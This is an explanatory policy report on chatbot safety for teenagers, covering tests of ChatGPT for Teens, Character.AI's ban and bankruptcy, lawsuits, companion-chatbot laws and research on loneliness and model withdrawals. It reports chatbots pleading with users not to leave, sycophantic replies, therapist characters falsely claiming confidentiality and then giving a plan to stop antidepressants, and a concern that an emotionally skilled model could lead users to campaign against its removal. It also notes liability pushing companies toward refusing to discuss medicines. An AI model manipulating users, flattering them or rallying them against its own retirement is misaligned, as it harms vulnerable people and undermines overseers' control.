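Common Sense Media supported the idea in principle. On launch day, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that separate experiences for minors were "the right direction", but they wanted evidence that the protections worked. They also noted that teenagers could still make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic, which might encourage the attachment the new rules were meant to prevent.

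The homework feature did poorly in an early test described in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026). A Business Insider reporter posing as a 15-year-old asked for an 800-word essay on *The Crucible*. ChatGPT refused at first, but after a little persuasion it wrote 608 words and then 776.

### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, is a much larger test. Its testers tried more than 2,000 prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August and about as many after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September, then compared the results.

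The mental-health part used 390 different prompts. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. The testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
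| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give any crisis resource in 26% of the cases where the psychiatrists wanted one, up from 23% before, a difference of only about six prompts. The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for depression, though it rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol.

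The new settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI also introduced new models to ChatGPT in August, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that its test can't separate the effects of the two. It also didn't measure how often its testers agreed when they scored the replies.

The content of the replies was often good. ChatGPT refused to give a teenager with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories, recognised dangerous symptoms after purging and repeatedly told the teenager to talk to her mother. It refused explicit requests for sexual or romantic role-play both before and after the launch. These refusals depend partly on the product's filters, which have more to block with GPT-6 Luna because it scored worse than its predecessor on sexual content for under-18s.

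Before the launch, almost all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. When a tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, the reply contained no question about where the friend was. If OpenAI removed follow-up questions so that teenagers would chat less, it also removed useful safety checks. Many replies still ended with an offer to continue the conversation, such as help with planning healthy meals.

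The changes to ChatGPT's personality were hard to detect. Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects, and most replies were much the same as before the launch. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both times. It refused when a tester said they wanted to kiss, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as a partner would. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages.

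### The dispute over alerts and ages

OpenAI's objections mostly concern two other parts of the test. To study the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. They posed as four teenagers who openly discussed suicide, cutting, starving or purging in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

In the longer test with the mental-health prompts, parents received two alerts before the launch and two after. The alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message, while those after it arrived within the hour. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

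OpenAI replied that alerts can't arrive until the two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that many of the tests had ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for longer, but it didn't report how many or report their results separately. Its conclusion about account history therefore rests on a few alerts and an uncertain number of valid tests. OpenAI's explanation isn't very reassuring either, because the company mentioned the three-hour wait on its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings. Until then, parents who had just linked an account could have assumed that the alerts were already working.

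More alerts wouldn't always be better. One of the imaginary teenagers, Amara, lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to him might have put her in danger, so OpenAI has some reason to be cautious about alerting parents. That reason doesn't apply to a hotline number, which ChatGPT could give her without telling anyone.

For the age test, testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds but behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT sometimes correctly stated that the user was 13, but no account moved to the teenage settings.

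OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately uses several signals to predict a user's age and may take up to two weeks to do so (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI also has reason not to act on a single statement, because an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or copy a message from their child. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in distress. OpenAI says it gives these users some extra protection while it decides, though less than ChatGPT for Teens provides.

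OpenAI also said that its own, larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the test period. This could be true even if Common Sense Media's figures are right. More teenagers may have raised subjects that trigger a hotline, or the product may have displayed hotlines in situations that the 201 prompts didn't cover. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious conversations in which a hotline appeared.

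Some of the disagreement is about what a safeguard should do. During study hours set by a parent, a teenager can delete the word "@study" from a message and get the answer. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure, but OpenAI says it consulted teenagers and education experts and then designed study hours to be flexible.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests show that the protections work. The group receives money from OpenAI, according to KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, but the funding doesn't seem to have softened its verdict. The group's test didn't compare teenagers who use ChatGPT with teenagers who have lost access to it, so it can't show that a ban would make them safer.

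### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI has tried something close to what Common Sense Media recommends. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the app's main feature, by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours of chat a day, then gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and use more structured features, such as interactive stories in which they choose what happens next. The company also introduced its own age-prediction model and had outside companies check users whose age was in doubt.

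A ban is simpler to enforce than a safer teenage mode in that the company doesn't need to judge whether each open-ended reply suits a 14-year-old. But it still has to identify which users are minors, and a ban gives them more reason to hide their age, since a teenager who admits to being 14 loses the characters entirely instead of getting a tamer version of them.

Some teenagers looked for replacements, and small developers recruited them on Reddit. Those who moved to an app without moderators or a self-harm filter were probably worse off, and those who stopped using companion apps may have been better off, but nobody has measured how many did each.

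It is hard to tell how much the ban hurt the company, because its latest figure for monthly users may date from before the ban. The company was already losing money, so the ban can't be the main reason it went bankrupt.

### Why the limits apply only to teenagers

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that ChatGPT for Teens was an admission of guilt. In his view, OpenAI knows which features cause attachment and overuse, and has turned them off for teenagers but keeps them on for adults because they are profitable. An attached user sees more ads, is more likely to subscribe and is less likely to switch to a competitor.

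OpenAI replies that age changes what is acceptable. It wrote in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that teenagers have "different developmental needs than adults", and it points to research on how they differ in judging risk, controlling impulses and responding to their peers. Societies often restrict products such as whisky by age without concluding that they are unacceptable for adults.

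This reply works well for erotica and violent fiction, which many adults want and can recognise as fiction. It is weaker for features that offer adults little. An adult gains nothing from a false suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings, and a lonely man of 50 may be as likely to believe it as a boy of 16. The experiments on manipulative goodbyes involved adults, and the chatbots' pleas to stay kept them in the conversation too.

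Elgan's argument also overstates the difference between the adult and teenage versions of ChatGPT. He acknowledges that ChatGPT already deflects conversations about suicide for adults, with only slightly stricter rules for teenagers. The adult version had also improved greatly on OpenAI's own test for emotional reliance by October 2025. Common Sense Media found that replies to teenagers hardly changed after the launch, though they should have changed noticeably if OpenAI could simply switch off friend-like behaviour. Either OpenAI made less effort than it announced or the behaviour is harder to remove than Elgan assumes.

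Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, but the 17-year-old can lose those protections at 18. An adult with psychosis or an eating disorder gets the adult settings by default, although some of the teenage protections, such as limits on dieting content, might help them more than they would help most teenagers. OpenAI could let adults turn on those protections themselves, which would not require it to guess anyone's age.

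## Lawsuits, laws and customers that push companies to tighten

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s on 29 October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In the previous six months, a federal judge had let a bereaved mother's lawsuit go forward, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information about the company's safety measures, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most. The timing suggests that at least some outside pressure works, but each kind affects companies differently and leaves some products uncovered.

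### How pressure reaches a product

Lawsuits work mainly through their expected cost, which gives companies a reason to spend money on filters and testing before harm occurs. State governments can also sue for court orders that change the product. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, accusing it of failing to check ages or obtain parents' consent, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

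Regulators can act before a court hears any evidence. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. It fined the company €5 million two years later, partly because Replika had lacked an age check.

Apps depend on app stores to reach customers and on payment companies to charge them, and both can act within days. Apple's rules forbid overtly sexual apps. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid its adult games from search after payment companies objected to some of them, and a site selling explicit role-play runs the same risk. But these rules are mostly about sexual or illegal content, so they put little pressure on a company whose chatbot handles a suicidal user badly.

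Investors care about future lawsuits as well as current ones. Before Character.AI went bankrupt, a bank approached about 28 potential buyers and got one proposal, which the company couldn't use. According to a court declaration that Rijo quotes, buyers liked the product but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The company's next banker wrote the declaration to justify a short auction, so he had a reason to stress how few buyers there were. The company's heavy losses must have put some buyers off too. Still, the account fits what happened at OpenAI, where some investors thought erotica wasn't worth the risk to its reputation.

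Business customers have more power than individual users. A bank that buys an assistant for 20,000 employees can test it first, put conditions in the contract and leave if a scandal makes the brand embarrassing. But the bank will mostly test how the assistant handles work, which reveals little about how it responds to a lonely teenager. Small companion apps usually have no business customers, so they don't face this pressure.

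### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, she alleged that the company had used a manipulative, human-like chatbot to draw him into a sexual relationship and had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google, which had rehired the app's founders and licensed its technology.

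The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words as speech. It also argued that product-liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, didn't apply because the app wasn't a product.

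In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the negligence and product-liability claims to continue (Wondrasek, *Character.AI Lawsuits 2026*). She dismissed only the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where Garcia complained about the ideas its characters expressed. A company could therefore be liable for defects in its app's design even if the law protected everything its chatbot wrote.

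The judge wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such cases, overstates the ruling when it reports that the court "specifically rejected" the First Amendment argument.

No court answered that question in this case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, Fortune reported. The court dismissed the Garcia case in October 2026 after the settlement. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but don't have to, and neither a jury nor an appeals court has tested it.

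The settlement also means the public will learn less about what the company knew. The case had reached the exchange of internal documents in September 2025. That month, in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent in another lawsuit accused Character.AI of fighting to keep the case out of public view. The parent asked Congress to preserve families' right to go to court and to require independent certification of AI products before release.

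### The cases against OpenAI and Google

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and many other families have followed. By 1 December 2026, the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over, but each family still has to prove its own claim.

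One father alleges that dark philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. In a suit covered by CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Florida has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman.

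These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes responsibility. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. In many of the cases, it will be hard to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, since people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are often already in danger. The families may find it easier to show that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations, because the company itself wrote that they did.

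Google faces claims over Character.AI, a product it didn't run. A suit filed in California in August 2026 names Google as a defendant along with Character.AI and its two founders, according to Gibbs Mura, the law firm that filed it. In the earlier Garcia ruling, Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. If other courts agree, companies that supply models could have to pay when an app built on their technology harms someone, which would give them a reason to check on their customers. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, also sued Google over its own assistant, Gemini, alleging that it drew his son into a fatal delusion.

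### What California and New York require

California and New York have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. The law firm Baker McKenzie compares their definitions and main duties.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Products covered | Chatbots with adaptive, human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs | Systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship through memory, unprompted questions about feelings and personal conversation |
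| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | When a reasonable person might be misled | At regular intervals |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published prevention protocol | A protocol for detection and referral to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Replika easily fits both definitions. ChatGPT probably fits California's, because many people use it for companionship and the law's exceptions are for narrower tools, such as customer-service bots and voice-controlled speakers. Video-game characters are exempt only if they can't hold a conversation about anything besides the game.

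New York's definition depends more on particular features. An assistant that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings unprompted may fall outside it, as may a role-play character that only continues a story. A company could escape the law by removing unprompted questions about feelings, including ones that serve as safety checks.

Neither law sets a standard for how often a chatbot must respond well. A company can publish a protocol, build a filter that catches only the most explicit messages and still argue that it has complied. From July 2027, California will require annual reports on how many times each company referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral, because 500 referrals could mean that a company has a good filter and few users in danger, or a poor filter and many users in danger.

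California's extra protections for minors, such as break reminders, apply only when the company knows a user's age, which gives companies some reason not to find out.

Both laws were in force when Liao and colleagues ran MIRROR-Eval, but their simulated users lived in Singapore, where the laws don't apply. Repeating the test from New York and California and recording any pop-up messages would be a simple way to check whether companies comply.

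### Federal and European action

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. The orders are for a study, and they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law or require changes to a product. The FTC sent similar orders to social-media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report almost four years later, so the study is a slow form of pressure. Answering the questions may have a quicker effect, because a company has to write down what it knows about harm to children and can't easily claim ignorance later.

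The FTC has much stronger powers when it brings a case. In 2022, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data that its Kurbo app collected from children, along with any models built on that data. Losing a model would hurt a chatbot company far more than a modest fine. Jones reports that state attorneys general have cited such deletion orders in Character.AI's bankruptcy and asked the judge to exclude sensitive conversations, and the models trained on them, from the sale.

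Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The law applies to images like those Grok produced, not to conversations. The CHATBOT Act, a bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

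The European Union's AI Act goes further, at least as written. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely 13-year-old not to leave might break this rule, but a regulator would have to show both that it distorted the child's behaviour and that significant harm was likely. Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

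### Why liability deters small companies less

All the lawsuits depend on the defendant being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people or companies with few assets take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own.

Suppose a companion app has a 10% chance of causing $500m in harm, and a $20m precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50m, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the company has only $50m in assets. If the harm occurs, it loses those assets and the victims bear the other $450m. The company expects to pay only $5m, so skipping the precaution saves it $15m on average.

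In general, if *p* is the probability of harm, *H* its size and *A* the company's assets, the company expects to pay *p* × min(*H*, *A*). The same risk then leads to different decisions:

| Company's assets | Expected payment | Buys the $20m precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $0.1m | No |
| $50m | $5m | No |
| $200m | $20m | Indifferent |
| $500m or more | $50m | Yes |

Shavell also found that the legal rule can affect whether a company takes a precaution. Suppose the precaution only reduced the risk from 10% to 4%, and the company had $250m. If the company had to pay for any harm, however careful it had been, the precaution would cut its expected payout by 6% of $250m, or $15m. That is less than the precaution would cost, so the company wouldn't take it. If the company had to pay only when it had been careless, the precaution would remove its whole expected payout of 10% of $250m, or $25m,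 so the company would take it. A company with $50m would skip the precaution under either rule.

One remedy is to require companies to carry insurance. An insurer covering the full $500m would charge at least $50m without the precaution and very little with it, which would make the precaution worth buying. But the insurer would need a reliable way to tell whether a precaution works, and existing tests often give conflicting results.

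The model leaves out some things that make small companies more careful, such as their founders' consciences and the fear of criminal charges. But a tiny app like Seewa AI has almost nothing to lose in a civil suit, and few lawyers would bother to sue it. Lawsuits therefore put the most pressure on companies like OpenAI and Google, which already have safety teams. Rules that a regulator can enforce before anyone is hurt work better against small apps, provided the regulator can find the apps.

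### Claims against a bankrupt company

Character.AI is in bankruptcy, which automatically freezes most lawsuits against it. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to restate that this freeze applies worldwide. Families can still file claims in the bankruptcy, but they have to share what is left with other creditors. States can generally continue suits that enforce consumer-protection laws, though they can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy.

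There may be little money left for the families. Character.AI owed more than $50m when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney had paid $7.5m of its price before the filing. The rest of Disney's price and the cash part of the winning bid for the app total about $37m, but the costs of the case and any lenders with collateral must be paid first. Families might recover more if the company has liability insurance. In October, Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

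Character.AI's buyer should be largely protected from old claims, because the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. This protection makes the app worth more to a buyer, which raises money for the families, but it also lets the app continue under an owner that doesn't have to pay for most of the harm the app has already done. The buyer says it will keep the existing safety standards. Dozens of states wanted firmer promises and proposed nine conditions, but the standard sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The judge could still add conditions when he rules on the sale.

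People who haven't sued yet are in the weakest position. The company says its roughly 163 million past and present users aren't creditors it must notify, and that even emailing them all would cost too much. It planned instead to post a notice on its blog and link to it from the app. A parent whose child deleted the app a year ago could easily miss the deadline for filing a claim.

Google and the founders are not bankrupt, so plaintiffs have good reason to pursue them instead of the company that ran the app. To succeed, plaintiffs will need to show that each was responsible for the harm, which is harder than showing that the company was.

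### Why reputation is a weak check

Companies with dangerous products sometimes lose customers even when nobody sues. People avoid a restaurant after a food poisoning outbreak because they hear about it and can eat elsewhere. But chatbot conversations are private, and a user who gets a harmful reply may not recognise it as harmful. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the sycophantic replies that made them less willing to apologise.

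Characters can also mislead users about the product itself. In *No license required*, written for two consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most popular therapist characters on Character.AI. All five claimed that their conversations were confidential, though the company's terms allow it to share users' data. Two at first discouraged the tester from stopping antidepressants but later gave the tester a plan to stop. A user who tried either one for ten minutes before subscribing would probably have thought it responsible.

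Buyers have few other ways to judge a chatbot's safety. App-store ratings measure whether people enjoy an app, and independent tests cover a small share of products and go out of date when a company changes its model. A company that halves its rate of dangerous replies can't easily prove it to customers, so the spending attracts few new ones. Parents may care more about safety than their children do, but they rarely see the conversations.

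Public scandals inform buyers, but mainly about failures that are easy to share in a screenshot, such as a sexualised photograph, rather than harms that develop over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Even a very visible scandal may not drive customers away, since Grok's share of the US market rose during the month when its sexualised images were in the news.

### The objection to broad rules

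By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills about chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, but argues that many of the bills copy rules that failed for social media.

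It argues that age checks for everyone force adults to hand over personal information, that bans cut children off from useful tools, and that vague definitions of harm and different rules in each state complicate compliance. Ambrose also opposes legal time limits and rules aimed at sycophancy. The report instead proposes a setting on a child's phone or computer that tells every app the user is underage, better parental controls, and specific rules for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

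A patchwork of state laws burdens companies, especially small ones. OpenAI can pay lawyers to read 50 laws, but a careful company with seven employees can't, so it might withdraw from some states while a careless one ignores the laws and stays. Lawsuits can also make companies too cautious. A company may have to pay if its medical advice kills someone, but it earns nothing extra when the same kind of advice saves a life, so it may refuse to discuss medicines at all.

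But the argument is weaker against the laws already in force. California and New York both require a suicide protocol and a notice that the chatbot isn't human, and a company could meet most of both laws' requirements with one set of features. Neither law requires every adult to prove their age. The device setting is a good idea because parents would need to enter a child's age only once, but it depends on parents turning it on. It also wouldn't protect adults, and several of the people whose families are suing OpenAI were adults.

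Hengesbach and Winters propose rules that avoid some of ITIF's objections. They want companies to test chatbots for safety and publish the results, and the law to stop chatbots from claiming professional licences they don't have. Publishing results wouldn't require an age check or ban any subject, and it would let buyers compare products. Companies would still have an incentive to choose flattering tests, so the rules would have to specify the tests or let outsiders run them. A single federal standard would remove the patchwork of state laws, but its effect on safety would depend on how strict it was and whether states could go beyond it.

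## The case for letting adults choose

Most new chatbot laws focus on children, but stricter products also restrict adults, most of whom are in no danger. Some adults want erotica, violent fiction, blunt advice or a romantic companion, and object when a company or government decides these are bad for them.

### Liberty and consent

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. He thought others could try to persuade adults for their own good, but not force them. By this standard, known as the harm principle, society should leave alone a woman who writes erotica with a chatbot every evening, or a widower who calls one his wife. Neither harms anyone else, though their friends may find it sad. Adults can already buy violent novels and pornography, so a ban on similar material from a chatbot needs some further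 justification.

Sam Altman made a similar argument in October 2025 when he defended OpenAI's plan to allow erotica. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." The argument is especially strong for a company as large as OpenAI, because its staff's views on good taste affect what hundreds of millions of people can write with its help.

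However, Mill was mainly concerned with legal punishment and social pressure. A company that declines to offer erotica punishes nobody, just as a bookshop punishes nobody by not stocking a book. The harm principle is therefore a stronger objection to a law against romantic chatbots than to OpenAI's decision to shelve its adult mode.

Mill's principle also depends on people knowing what they are choosing. He thought a passer-by could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Some companion apps create a comparable problem. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can react when someone tries to leave. In the farewell experiments, chatbots that pleaded or hinted at a secret kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. Those people had agreed to a conversation, but not to being pressured to continue it. Consent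 on the first day also means less if the user becomes attached over the following months without noticing. These are good reasons to stop chatbots from pleading, but they don't justify banning the story that came before the goodbye.

### Evidence that companions reduce loneliness

Choice matters more if the product does people some good. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments. In one, people rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after spending 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity.

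| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger. The change in loneliness after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. The researchers had to exclude about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held with those people included.

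In a longer experiment, people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. The 314 who finished scored about six points lower on loneliness after each session than before it. Their scores after chatting were also about five points lower than those of a control group of 362 people who only answered the questions. But loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and no faster in the chatbot group. The chatbot seems to have given people some relief each day without a benefit that grew over time.

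A third experiment, with 1,381 people, is the most relevant to differences between products. All three of its chatbots ran on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, an assistant that avoided emotional replies reduced it by 2.1, and a chatbot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no significant effect. The companion helped more mainly because people felt heard. Making every chatbot cold would therefore remove much of the benefit to lonely people, although the assistant in the experiment was colder than ordinary ChatGPT.

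All these results depend on people's own ratings, mostly given within minutes of a conversation. The studies were plainly about loneliness, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The team found the main result again without asking about loneliness beforehand, which makes such guessing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The most striking claim of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without being asked about it that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. About 63% reported at least one benefit, such as having a friend who didn't judge them. Among the students who didn't mention suicide, 23% said Replika encouraged their relationships with people,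 while 8% said it replaced those relationships. The rest reported neither.

These accounts deserve serious attention, but nobody can tell from them how many suicide attempts Replika prevented. The survey had no control group, and it left out people who had quit within a month, including anyone Replika may have made worse. The students were also using Replika as it was in late 2021, when it combined its language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users to a crisis line if they typed certain words about suicide. When Liao and colleagues tested Replika in 2026, it did very badly with suicidal users. The survey therefore supports companions with good safeguards more than it supports companions without them.

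Longer studies are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, found a statistically detectable but tiny link between sustained use and lower well-being, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier use. The researchers measured later use, contact with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the app. A two-week trial with new students, in which a chatbot did no better than a journal, is stronger evidence against lasting benefits. Students in that trial who texted each other did become less lonely, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that they had met briefly in person first.

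An average may also hide opposite effects. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research whose results depend on a person's age, attachment style and pattern of use. A companion might help a housebound man with few visitors and harm a student who stays in to talk to it. This gives some support to individual choice, since a single rule will suit one of them badly, but either of them may not choose well.

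### Replika's change in February 2023

Restrictions can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. After Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika on 3 February 2023, the company removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, without warning. The feature had been part of a $19.99-a-month subscription. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and companions that had flirted with them the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

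In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. They found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those percentages refer to the same posts, the number rose from about four to about 63. The increase is serious but involves a small minority of the people posting.

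The same team's surveys help explain the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users from Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 users expected to mourn losing Replika more than losing a favourite app, car or game character, but less than losing a pet. Both samples came from fan communities, so casual users are probably less attached.

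Replika's change was one of many. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company altered, limited or closed a companion that people were using. Companies made half of these changes for safety, legal or regulatory reasons, a category that includes copyright claims and app-store rules. For 19 of the cases, the team used software to look for signs of distress in about seven million Reddit posts and comments.

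After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. The second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Two features of the changes made a larger difference:

- If a change took away something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than if it didn't.
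- If the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old version for a while, the odds of expressing loneliness rose 49% more.

In 22 of the 30 cases, the company offered no such help. The researchers generally included a change only if users had reacted badly in public or had lost their companion altogether, so the list probably makes changes look more harmful than they usually are. The results are also based on Reddit posts, not clinical diagnoses. Even so, they suggest that a company can keep a restriction and reduce its harm by handling it better.

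### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice.

Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates its popularity among people who had the choice, since free users couldn't select it. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

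They had other objections besides losing a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person had used it as a creative partner in a business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected to losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

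*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Some users also objected to a September 2025 safety measure that could move a sensitive conversation to a different model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account, so they reflect the views of committed campaigners rather than typical users.

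### Grief and dependence

The same distress can also be an argument for restrictions. If people are this upset when a product changes, they may already have been depending on it too much. OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety concern, because an emotionally skilled model could lead its users to campaign against its removal. An older study of 582 Reddit posts, described in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, also found a worrying kind of attachment, in which users felt that Replika had needs of its own and that they had to look after it.

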